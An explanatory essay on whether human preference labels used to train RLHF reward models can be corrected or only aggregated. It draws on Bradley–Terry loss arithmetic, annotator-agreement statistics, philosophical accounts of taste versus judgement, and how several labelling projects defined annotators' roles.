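# Can human preference labels be corrected, or only aggregated, when training reward models?

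## What is a preference label, and what would it mean to correct one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text. This makes them fluent, but a likely continuation of a question is not always a good answer. Developers therefore add a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's responses and their judgments guide what it learns.

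A preference label records a person's judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another. The person who supplies the label is called an annotator. Some projects instead collect a score for each response and infer that the higher-scoring one is preferred. "Better" can mean that the annotator likes the response more, which nobody else is in a position to dispute, or that the response does the job properly, which can be false.

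Developers rely on comparisons because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The technique worked on simulated robots and video games before it reached chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which looked better. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of them was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

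### From prompt to trained system

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reduces the procedure for language models to four steps. Annotators rank several responses to a prompt. If more than one person ranked the same responses, some rule combines their rankings. The results are used to train a reward model, which can score any response. The reward model then guides the training of the language model.

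OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's service, plus some that contractors wrote. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced far more preference labels. About 40 contractors did this work, and to save money, most comparisons had only one annotator.

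The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced so that it took in a prompt and a response and returned a single number instead of text. In the final step, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The scores replace annotators' judgments at this stage, so a mistake the reward model learned from its labels affects answers that no annotator has compared. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. Coyne holds that almost all the questions about annotators also apply to these methods.

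More recent datasets collect more detail from each annotator. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-point scale, from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their rating in a sentence or two. But according to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, nearly everyone trains on which response was preferred and ignores how strongly.

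The same lecture presents preferences as a tool for cases with no right answer, such as choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. But about a third of the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference come from science, mathematics and programming, where a response can be plainly wrong. A label doesn't show whether the winning response is correct, because it only ranks that response above the other one, and Lambert points out that both may be incorrect.

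### How scores become probabilities

Most reward models learn from labels by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 0.85 in favour of A gives about 70%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3.00 and 2.15 give the same prediction as −1.00 and −1.85. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

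Training needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit the labels, and this measure is the loss. For one label it is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Suppose the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.70, or about 0.36. If she chose B, it is −log 0.30, or about 1.2. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the labels. A label for B therefore pulls the two scores together, whatever the annotator's reason for choosing B. The loss depends only on the two scores and which response the annotator chose, so it doesn't account for whether either response is true.

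### Several annotators, one target

When five people label the same pair and split three to two, the developer has to decide what the reward model should learn from them. One option is to keep the majority verdict alone. The pair then enters the training data as a win for A, exactly as it would if all five had agreed. The alternative is a soft label, the share of annotators who preferred a response, here 0.6. The loss becomes

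loss = −[0.6 × log P(A preferred to B) + 0.4 × log P(B preferred to A)]

and it is smallest when the predicted probability of A is itself 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. (Entering the five votes as five separate labels has the same effect.) A four-to-one split would call for a gap of about 1.39. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook that covers the same loss, describes training as moving the predicted win rates toward the rates observed among people.

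*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which approaches AI through the theory of voting, favours soft labels where disagreement is legitimate, because they preserve it. But they preserve it only in part. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can represent a divided vote only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' scores. A small gap may therefore mean either that everyone found the responses about equally good or that two camps felt strongly in opposite directions. The result is also not a neutral measure of what people want, because the loss has a built-in rule for combining votes, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

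Inter-annotator agreement measures how often different people give the same label to the same item. The simplest version is a percentage, such as the roughly 73% agreement among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data. Because two people tossing coins would agree half the time, many projects instead report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. When two annotators prefer opposite responses, a weighted kappa also counts the disagreement as worse if both said "much better" than if both said "slightly better".

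Published agreement figures depend heavily on how the labels were processed before agreement was measured. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their dataset and 0.878 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of comparisons on which annotators disagree, reports 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 comparisons and 0.268 for another dataset, MultiPref. Filtering probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels on each pair that are closest to one another and drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports applying a similar rule to the scores in an earlier dataset of the series and excluding about half of all annotations.

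In an invented example, five annotators compare two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and they answer −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The rule keeps the first three answers, averages and rounds them to −2, and records a clear win for the first response with close agreement. It discards the answers of two people who firmly preferred the second response, without anyone checking whether they were right.

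Aggregating, or pooling, labels means combining several people's labels into one output by a rule, without judging whether any of them is right. Correcting a label means changing, discounting or discarding it because it fails a standard other than agreement with the majority. By these definitions, majority voting is aggregation, and so is the filter that keeps the three closest answers, even though it discards labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a wide spread of answers could mean either that the task was too subjective or that the annotators missed something important. The filter treats both cases the same way, although only the second involves a mistake to correct.

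### Two cases with the same votes

In one invented case, a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. One response is warm and reassuring but gives a dose well above the safe limit. The other is plain, almost curt, but gives the right dose. Three of five annotators prefer the warm response.

In the tone case, a user asks when a museum opens. Both responses give the correct hours. One begins with a cheerful greeting and the other with a neutral one, and three of five annotators prefer the cheerful version.

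The label data are identical for the two pairs of responses. In each, the majority prefers the friendlier response, the soft label is 0.6 and the target gap is about 0.41. Agreement is also the same, since a three-to-two split means that only four of the ten possible pairs of voters agree. The reward model also takes the text of the responses as input, and it may learn something about doses or greetings from other labels in the dataset, but these two sets of votes affect its scores in the same way. Yet only the first majority, which favored the wrong dose, seems to be mistaken. The size of the majority has little to do with this, since a unanimous vote for the wrong dose would seem no less mistaken, even though it would count as perfect agreement.

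### Four things that correcting can mean

Suppose somebody wants to correct the three labels in the dosage case. What there is to put right depends on how they came about.

The annotator may have made a slip, meaning to choose the plain response but clicking on the other. The correct label is then the one she intended, and asking her again would settle which that was. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips without trying to find them. They assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, reasoning that people err at some constant rate however obvious the choice. This assumption caps the predicted probability at 95%, so a mistaken label against an obvious winner adds at most about 3 to the loss. Without it, the loss from such a label would have no upper limit.

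Perhaps more likely, she believed the dose was correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Her belief about the response was false, and checking the packet would have shown her that. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to check claims on the internet for this sort of reason. Such a correction doesn't change her values, because she already wanted a safe answer and was wrong about which one it was. The two dissenters complicate this, because they may have chosen the plain response out of irritation with gushing prose, without looking at the dose. Their label would then be right for an unrelated reason.

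An annotator can also know the facts but misapply a criterion. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They made an exception for a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes domain such as medical advice. An annotator who noticed the wrong dose but used the exception to excuse it would have misapplied the rule, and a supervisor could show her the relevant line. But this kind of correction is only as good as the criterion behind it, and the project did not always use the same one. When it collected training labels, it told annotators to put helpfulness first, so the same label might have been defensible under those instructions if the annotator considered a response with a dangerous dose helpful.

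Finally, she may have known that the dose was wrong and read her instructions properly, but thought that comforting a worried person mattered more. She would then accept a different label only if her values changed, which might happen after she heard about a patient who took the advice. A change in what the annotator values is also the only kind of change possible in the tone case, where nobody slipped, no fact is in dispute and no instruction mentions greetings. An annotator who enjoys a cheerful opening may come to find it cloying. It is much harder than it was with the packet to say whether she has corrected an error or just acquired a different taste.

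A label alone does not show which of these histories produced it. Why, then, are the three votes for the wrong dose a mistake, when the three votes for the cheerful greeting look like a matter of taste? Could anyone show the difference without substituting their own preferences for the annotators'?

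## What separates a mere preference from a judgement backed by criteria?

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume describes a view that separates sentiment, meaning what a person feels about something, from judgement. On this view, "All sentiment is right; because sentiment has a reference to nothing beyond itself." A judgement refers to the facts, so it can be wrong. Of a thousand different opinions on one question, only one is true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object can all be right.

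A mere preference is a liking that needs no justification and cannot be wrong about the thing liked. A judgement backed by criteria is meant to meet a standard, so reasons count for or against it and it can be wrong. These definitions suggest four tests for telling the two apart, and the dosage and tone cases show how far each test works.

### Can the speaker be mistaken?

An annotator who says she enjoyed the cheerful greeting more can hardly be wrong about the greeting, even if she misclicks, because she is only reporting its effect on her. But if she says the warm response answers the dosage question better, checking the packet could show that she is wrong.

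Hume accepts only part of the school's view. He thinks that ranking John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with Milton is as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as a mountain. People treat tastes as equal, he says, only "where the objects seem near an equality". The two museum answers are nearly equal, but if the cheerful one took three paragraphs to reach the opening hours, others could challenge an annotator's judgement that it was still the better answer.

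Hume also notices that some florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. The annotator sees the greeting once, but someone who uses the chatbot every day will see it hundreds of times. The annotator's liking cannot be wrong, and she may report it accurately, but her label may still be a poor guide to how she would feel after a month. A developer who treats it as a forecast of lasting satisfaction can therefore be mistaken.

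### Do reasons bear on the verdict?

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre compares two replies to someone who asks why she should do something. "Because I wish it" gives her a reason only if she has the right relationship to the speaker, for instance if she loves him or works for him. "Because it is your duty" appeals to a criterion, and if it is a good reason, it is equally good whoever gives it.

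The same contrast holds between the two cases. "That dose could damage the user's liver" counts against the warm response whichever annotator points it out, while "I like a bit of cheer" explains one annotator's choice without giving the others a reason to change theirs. But whether a choice is a mere preference depends on the situation as well as on the kind of feature in dispute. If the user had asked for a funeral home's opening hours, a colleague could fairly object to the cheerful greeting, and "I like a bit of cheer" would be a weak defence.

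A verdict can also claim everyone's agreement without having criteria to support it. In Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), a man who calls Canary wine agreeable does not mind being corrected to "It is agreeable to me", because he was only speaking for himself. Someone who calls a building beautiful "demands the same delight from others" and thinks less of them if they do not feel it. He makes this claim "just as if it were objective", but he has no rule that could compel anyone to agree, since people want to look for themselves and will not let an argument settle whether a flower is beautiful. For Kant, only verdicts about what is good rest on a concept of the thing, and these can be supported with reasons.

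The dosage label is a verdict about what is good in this sense, because the answer serves a purpose. The greeting is merely agreeable. Lambert uses a pair of poems about a goldfish as his example of a choice with no right answer, but they may belong with the beautiful. An annotator who calls one of them the better poem probably means more than that she liked it, though she may be unable to name a criterion. *Ogilby, Milton, Canary Wine, and the Red Scorpion* (2013), a commentary on Hume and Kant, describes how people usually ask someone who prefers Ogilby to Milton to compare the two poets again. A second comparison can change a verdict without supplying a rule, so a verdict may be correctable before anyone can state the standard it failed.

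### Does disagreement imply that someone is wrong?

If a label for the cheerful greeting means "I liked this one more", five annotators who split three to two have not contradicted one another, because each has only described her own preference. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, uses this point to show that "good" cannot simply mean "I like it". In his example, Vito says that motherhood is good and Michael says that it is not. If they were only reporting their own preferences, both reports could be true and they would not disagree, which Lenman finds incredible. The dosage votes resemble this exchange. One annotator says the warm response is better and another denies it, and they cannot both be right about which answer gives a safe dose.

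Defenders of "faultless disagreement" think that two people can truly disagree without either being wrong. For example, one person says that liquorice is tasty and the other answers, "No, it isn't." The "no" would be out of place if they were only describing themselves, but it is hard to say what either has got wrong. Max Kölbel and other relativists explain this by making the truth of such claims relative to a standard of taste, so that each person's claim is true by her own standard. Critics reply that if both claims are true in this way, the two people no longer seem to disagree. Relativists answer that they still disagree because nobody can accept both claims by a single standard.

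Hume reached a similar conclusion without a theory of truth. He blamed most conflicts of taste on a defect in one party, such as prejudice or lack of practice, but he allowed for differences of temperament, age and country that are "entirely blameless on both sides". A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and none of these choices is a correction of the others. The tone case fits this description well. If the developer can use only one greeting, the annotators disagree about which it should be, though none of them need be mistaken. Not knowing the safe limit for a painkiller is different, because it is a lack of information rather than a matter of temperament.

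People's judgements can also differ because of their positions. *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which an observer on Earth and one in space may judge the moon's size relative to the sun differently. Each can describe the view accurately, and each would see what the other sees if they swapped places. Sen also counts knowledge of a language or a concept as part of a person's position. A beginner may find an explanation of tax law clear while an accountant finds it slow. Both are right about how it reads from their own position, and neither has a peculiar taste. A developer therefore needs to know who the explanation was for.

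### Can there be expertise?

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The bystanders laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. In the dosage case, the packet corresponds to the key. A pharmacist could have noticed the wrong dose without the packet, and her vote deserves more weight than the vote of someone who had to guess.

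No independent fact can show which preference about tone is correct, but a weaker form of expertise is still possible. Kant mentions a host who knows how to please all his guests, so people say he has taste. The host's rules are generalisations from experience, and his guests' reactions can prove him wrong. A designer may likewise be good at predicting which greeting most users will enjoy. This makes her an expert on what other people like, but it gives her no authority to tell annotators that they should have liked something else.

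Hume's standard of taste for poems and other works of art is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense and a fine eye for detail, who have practised and made comparisons, and who are free from prejudice. This standard still pools opinions, but it first screens the people who hold them. Hume admits that such critics are hard to find, but insists that whether someone has these qualities is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". This matters because the standard would be circular if it selected critics by their preferences, for example by admitting only people who preferred Milton.

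He also describes how to correct a bad critic who sticks to his own feelings. One states a principle, gives examples in which the critic's own taste confirms it, and then shows that it applies to the case he got wrong. The critic has to conclude that the fault is his. With the dosage label, a supervisor could show the annotator two equally curt answers, one giving the right dose and the other an unsafe one. If she picks the safe answer, she has accepted that safety counts. The supervisor can then show her that the warm response contains the unsafe dose. If she changes her label, she is applying a standard she already used, not adopting someone else's preference. The procedure gives no grounds for correcting her in the tone case, where she can choose the cheerful greeting every time and be consistent.

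### When a count of preferences answers the wrong question

The philosopher Mark Sagoff made the best-known argument against treating judgements as preferences in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), a book about environmental policy. He objected to a form of cost-benefit analysis in which economists ask people how much they would pay for something like a clean river, then add up the answers. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, reports that many people refuse to name a sum or give an infinite one. Economists tended to see this as irrational or as a bargaining tactic, but Sagoff took it as a sign that the question was absurd. He argued that people who call pollution wrong are stating an opinion they can defend, and that pricing this opinion as if it were a want is a category mistake.

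In one comparison, Sagoff imagines a criminal court that asks jurors which verdict they would like before they hear any evidence, then convicts or acquits according to the net benefit. Keat agrees that this is ludicrous but thinks Sagoff cannot explain why. Sagoff wanted public debate to rest on virtues such as tolerance and a willingness to listen, with no fixed method. Keat objects that jurors with these virtues could still offer any consideration at all as a reason. The court's procedure is ludicrous because it counts the jurors' wishes and ignores the criteria that trials have, including rules of evidence.

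Criteria in Keat's sense need not work like a formula. He takes his model from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists compare theories by their predictive power, simplicity and consistency with other theories, among other things. When these criteria favour different theories, scientists have to weigh them and may reasonably remain unsure. An annotator who must balance truthfulness against helpfulness is in much the same position, and her verdict does not become a matter of taste just because she cannot calculate it.

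The jury comparison suggests that the dosage votes are the wrong thing to count if they record which answer the annotators enjoyed. It does not rule out voting, since jurors who have heard the evidence may still vote, and each vote then reports a belief about guilt, which can be true or false. Sagoff's argument therefore concerns what votes should record, and leaves open whether the majority is a good guide when they record the right thing.

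Keat also doubts that Sagoff drew the line in the right place. Sagoff contrasted citizens, who judge what is right for the community, with consumers, who pursue what they want. When he asked his students about a ski resort that Disney planned to build in Sequoia National Park, many said they would visit it, but nearly all said the government should not allow it. Keat points out that the students would have faced a harder question if Sagoff had asked them to consider other people's enjoyment, because citizens may value consumption too. Consumers also make judgements, which can be wrong, about whether a purchase will improve their lives. Sagoff's later chapter *Values and Preferences* (2007) similarly denies that getting what one prefers always makes one better off. Even an annotator who thinks only of herself may therefore choose a response for reasons that others could criticise.

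In economics, Arrow had drawn a related distinction decades earlier, between a person's tastes and her values, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the article in which he proved his theorem on the limits of combining rankings. She ranks states of society by her tastes when she considers only what she would consume in each, and by her values when she adds her general standards of fairness, or perhaps her wish to outdo the neighbours. He says that markets take only tastes into account. But he calls the distinction "by no means clear cut", and gives the example of someone who enjoys the sight of a neighbour's well-kept lawn.

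Arrow's distinction between narrow and wide concerns differs from the distinction between likings and judgements. Someone's pleasure in a neighbour's lawn extends beyond their own property, yet it needs no justification. A belief about which painkiller will help one's own headache can be false, even though it concerns nobody else. Arrow adds that formal theory cannot distinguish a dislike of factory smoke on one's land from a dislike of other people's religion far away. Somebody has to decide which preferences count, and he regards that decision as itself a value judgement. Anyone who sorts preference labels into tastes and judgements is making a value judgement too.

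In a 1977 article, Sen separated combining people's interests from combining their judgements about what society should do. Gilardone and Baujard recount that he objected to using one framework for every kind of social choice and found Arrow's inadequate for combining interests. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen considers voting natural for elections and committee decisions but unsuitable for measuring a society's welfare. People who do not vote still have interests, and a vote does not show how much one person gains compared with what another loses.

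The three-to-two vote on the greeting falls short for Sen's reasons. It omits the users who never label anything, and it counts an annotator who faintly prefers the cheerful version the same as one who can't stand it. Knowing more about people's preferences would not fix the vote on the dose, because if the dose is unsafe, it doesn't matter how strongly the three annotators feel or how many users agree with them. For that vote, we would need to know whether any of the annotators checked the dose.

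### If every evaluation expresses an attitude

Emotivists deny that evaluations state facts. A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that to call an act wrong is to express disapproval of it, and C. L. Stevenson later analysed "this is good" as roughly "I approve of this; do so as well." If emotivists are right, "the warm response is better" and "the cheerful greeting is nicer" both express attitudes, and it is hard to see how one could be a mistake and the other not.

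Lenman sets out two arguments for views of this family. The first is that accepting a value moves people to act, so if no belief can do that on its own, accepting a value must be more like having a desire. The second is that facts about value are hard to place. If they lie outside the natural world, it is a mystery how anyone learns about them. If they are part of it, two people who agreed on every natural fact could not coherently disagree about what is good, yet it seems they could. Lenman notes that philosophers dispute the premises of the first argument, and that many think such views fail to explain how evaluative words work inside longer sentences and inferences.

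Much of the dosage case holds even if both arguments succeed, because an emotivist can accept that there are facts about painkillers. Stevenson stressed that people's attitudes often differ because their beliefs do. Someone who approves of an answer because of a false belief about the dose may stop approving once they learn the belief is false.

Emotivism seems to threaten the authority of the criterion itself. MacIntyre complained that it also removes any real difference between giving people reasons and manipulating them, since both are ways of changing an attitude. If so, a supervisor who corrects an annotator has only changed her attitude.

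Lenman separates expressing a preference from reporting one. Someone who says that snow is white expresses a belief, but the remark is about snow. Similarly, someone who says that it is wrong to electrocute sheep may be expressing an attitude, but her reason is that it hurts them. She would not cite her disapproval as evidence, just as a detective would not cite his own belief as evidence of a suspect's guilt. Nor does she think that the act would become acceptable if she stopped minding it. On this view, known as expressivism, people can criticise their own preferences, and often do. Lenman borrows the example of a heroin addict who desperately wants the next dose but does not value it at all. An expressivist can also answer MacIntyre, because people have attitudes toward methods of persuasion and may condemn persuading someone by trickery but not by argument.

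Sagoff defended his position partly by claiming that values are real features of the world. Lenman calls the debate over that claim a red herring. He thinks that realists and expressivists can both reject the idea that preferences alone determine value, and that the important argument is the political one about how a community should make decisions. The distinction between liking and judging therefore requires people to treat some considerations as relevant to a verdict and others as irrelevant, and to hold themselves to this when it goes against them, but it does not require objective moral facts.

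The remaining annotator in the dosage case knows that the dose is unsafe and still ranks comfort higher. The packet contains nothing new to her. She may agree that a safe answer beats an unsafe one when the two are equally warm, so Hume's procedure would reveal no inconsistency in her views. A realist may say that she has missed a moral truth. An expressivist can also call her wrong and point to what happens to people who follow the advice, but has no further fact that would compel her to agree. A developer who overrules her is enforcing a criterion and has to defend it to people who might reject it. The criterion is easy to defend here, because someone who asks how much of a drug is safe presumably wants to avoid being harmed by it.

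### What one label can contain

The philosopher Daniel Hausman challenges the distinction between mere preferences and judgements backed by criteria. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that preferences, as economists use the idea, are total comparative evaluations. To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher after considering everything one thinks relevant. A woman who enjoys steak more than salad but orders the salad for her health prefers the salad, and only this overall ranking, together with her beliefs, explains her order. Her enjoyment of steak is one consideration among several. On this account, no preference stands apart from reasons, because every preference depends on beliefs that may be false and on a weighing of considerations that may be careless.

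Hausman's account describes preference labels well, because an annotator has to give one verdict on the whole response. But it does not show that there is always a correct verdict. After considering everything she finds relevant about the two museum greetings, an annotator may have no basis for choosing except that she likes one more. Her ranking is then a total evaluation that rests on a liking, and someone who weighed the same things just as carefully could rank the greetings the other way.

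The distinction therefore applies more readily to the grounds for a label than to the label itself. In the tone case, one annotator may choose the neutral greeting because exclamation marks annoy her. Another may choose it because she thinks a machine shouldn't feign delight at a question about museum hours. Their labels are identical, but the second annotator has given a reason that someone could argue with.

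Shared vocabulary can hide differences in criteria. Hume remarks that everybody praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but that this agreement disappears when critics discuss particulars, because they meant different things by the words. Five annotators may all say they chose the more "helpful" response when one means it was accurate and another means it was kind.

In the dosage case, suppose an annotator's verdict were a simple sum. She gives the warm response 2 points more than the plain one for its manner, and it wins by 2 because she believes both doses are safe. Then she reads the packet, takes 5 points off the warm response for its dangerous dose, and the plain response wins by 3. Her verdict has reversed, but she still values warmth at 2 points, and nothing on the packet counts against that. She would prefer a third response, with the right dose and the same warmth, to both of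 the others. If the developer only flips her label, the data will record a plain response beating a warm one, and from enough labels like that a reward model could learn to penalise warmth.

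## What are annotators being asked to supply?

An annotator who picks the warm response in the dosage case may have enjoyed it more, may believe its dose is correct, or may expect the developer to prefer it. Whether her label can be wrong depends on which question she was answering, and developers often leave this unclear. Coyne distinguishes three roles developers may want annotators to play: extension, evidence and authority.

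### Three roles

In the extension role, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge thousands of responses themselves. Annotators should answer as the designers would, even when they disagree with them. A label is wrong whenever the designers would have chosen differently, so the designers are free to overrule it. Even labels about taste can therefore be corrected. If the company wants a neutral greeting, an annotator who votes for the cheerful one because she likes it has made a mistake.

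When annotators supply evidence, they tell designers something new. It may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether most people in a country would find a joke offensive. Coyne thinks it would be irrational for designers to ignore such evidence just because they disagree with it. But stronger evidence can outweigh it, so a designer who has checked the dose on the packet may set aside three annotators' votes for the wrong one. Her own reaction to the joke, however, doesn't justify rejecting a sound survey of the community's views.

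Annotators with authority, whom Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", settle a question because of who they are. A lone annotator lacks this authority, but a group may gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. Those decisions then give the developer a reason to act whether or not they are correct, much as a law binds people who voted against it. Designers can't overrule the group merely because they would have decided differently, although Coyne accepts that the group's discretion may have limits.

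Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a company even though it pays them and writes their questions. Organisations can create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. The comparison holds only if the developer then lets the annotators judge independently.

### How the role shapes the work

Coyne recommends different ways of recruiting, questioning and checking annotators for each role, and of combining their labels.

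| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response fits company policy best? | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or among annotators | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among annotators | Majority verdict |
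| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement | The share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither kind of agreement | Open to argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

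Agreement among annotators is a good sign only if they are all trying to track the same thing. If a community is divided, an accurate survey will show the division, and a developer who drops the dissenters will misreport the community's views. For questions of fact, Coyne thinks a majority verdict may be defensible because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters who are each right more often than not is more likely to be right than any one of them.

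Agreement among annotators is a weak check on facts, because they can all choose the wrong dose. Coyne treats an answer key written by the designers as a mark of the extension role. A key that a pharmacist compiled from the packets would be different, because it would contain the safe dose, not the designers' preferences. It would be a better check on the dosage label than any measure of agreement.

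### Applying a guideline or giving a view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had earlier drawn a simpler contrast in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). In prescriptive annotation, the designers write down one view and annotators apply it, even if they disagree. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views and the dataset works like a survey. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its content policy, while a researcher who wants to know what people consider hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider both legitimate, but they object when designers don't choose between them, because the resulting data neither record people's beliefs properly nor reflect one belief consistently.

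When annotators disagree under a prescriptive guideline, either somebody misapplied it or the guideline is unclear, and the designers can fix both problems. Disagreement in descriptive data is harder to interpret because it may reflect a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and there is no designated right answer to show which.

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts, all of which had split earlier annotators two to one. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines and ignoring their own feelings. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a one-sentence definition.

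Pairs of annotators agreed 74% of the time in the descriptive group, 94% in the prescriptive group and 73% in the control group. The corresponding values of Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, were 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. (Two of these are low beside the percentages because most labels in those groups went the same way, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.)

The control group is the most relevant to preference labels. Its members were supposed to give an objective verdict, but without detailed criteria they disagreed about as much as people reporting their feelings. An instruction to choose the more "helpful" response may work no better. The prescriptive group's result shows that people can follow a detailed guideline, but not that the guideline was right about hate speech, because twenty people can also agree almost perfectly when they apply a bad rule.

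Prescriptive annotation resembles Coyne's extension role because the guideline contains the designers' view. Descriptive annotation can supply evidence about a community, or carry authority if the developer treats the result as binding. Questions of fact don't fit either kind well. An annotator checking a safe dose should rely on neither her feelings nor the company's opinion, though designers can at least use a guideline to instruct her to read the packet.

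### What five projects asked for

OpenAI's researchers openly adopted the extension role for InstructGPT. Coyne quotes their statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), they chose annotators by labelling some data themselves and measuring how often candidates agreed with them. Coyne reports a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

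Two earlier projects had used similar methods. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave its contractors instructions and about 100 comparisons labelled by the researchers. The paper warned against testing the finished system with the same contractors, because high marks would show that the system had learned to satisfy them, not that their labels captured what the researchers cared about.

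The other project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), exposed a difficulty with the extension role. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only 73%. On the hardest pairs of summaries, the figure fell to about 65%. When the designers disagree, an annotator has no right answer to give until they settle on one.

It is also unclear how much the screening for InstructGPT achieved. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened annotators did, and ranked the AI systems similarly. But the screening was partly meant to find people who were good at spotting harmful responses, so it may have had more effect on sensitive prompts than these overall figures suggest.

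Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach in 2022. According to Coyne, they left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI system, ignored how much the workers agreed, and banned only a few who did very poor work. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

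Coyne classifies this as evidence, which is debatable because workers who mean different things by "helpful" are not giving evidence about the same fact. Their votes may still show how people understand the word.

For a more recent dataset, Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues explicitly asked annotators for their personal preferences. They collected more than 233,000 comparisons during 2025 from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). The instructions began with "Personal Opinion Only". Annotators were to ignore what the company or anyone else might value, and to avoid the influence of news articles and other sources of information.

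These instructions suit the tone case but would be dangerous in the dosage case, because an annotator who followed them literally would not check the packet. Zhang and colleagues tried to keep physical health out of the prompts they generated for Community Alignment, but annotators also wrote their own prompts.

Some checks are still possible when annotators are asked for personal opinions. Zhang and colleagues included attention tests in which only one response was relevant. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, for example, the other responses might be about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The researchers also had auditors grade the reasons annotators gave for their choices, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. The attention tests were meant to identify people whose labels expressed no opinion because they hadn't read the responses,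 which didn't require comparing annotators' tastes. The audits were more demanding, because annotators had to explain their choices in detail, and someone who simply likes a greeting may have little to explain.

### When the roles conflict

A developer may want annotators to serve as both extension and authority, but Coyne argues that the two roles can't be combined. A company can't claim that the public decided something if it recruited only people who agreed with it and overruled them when they later disagreed.

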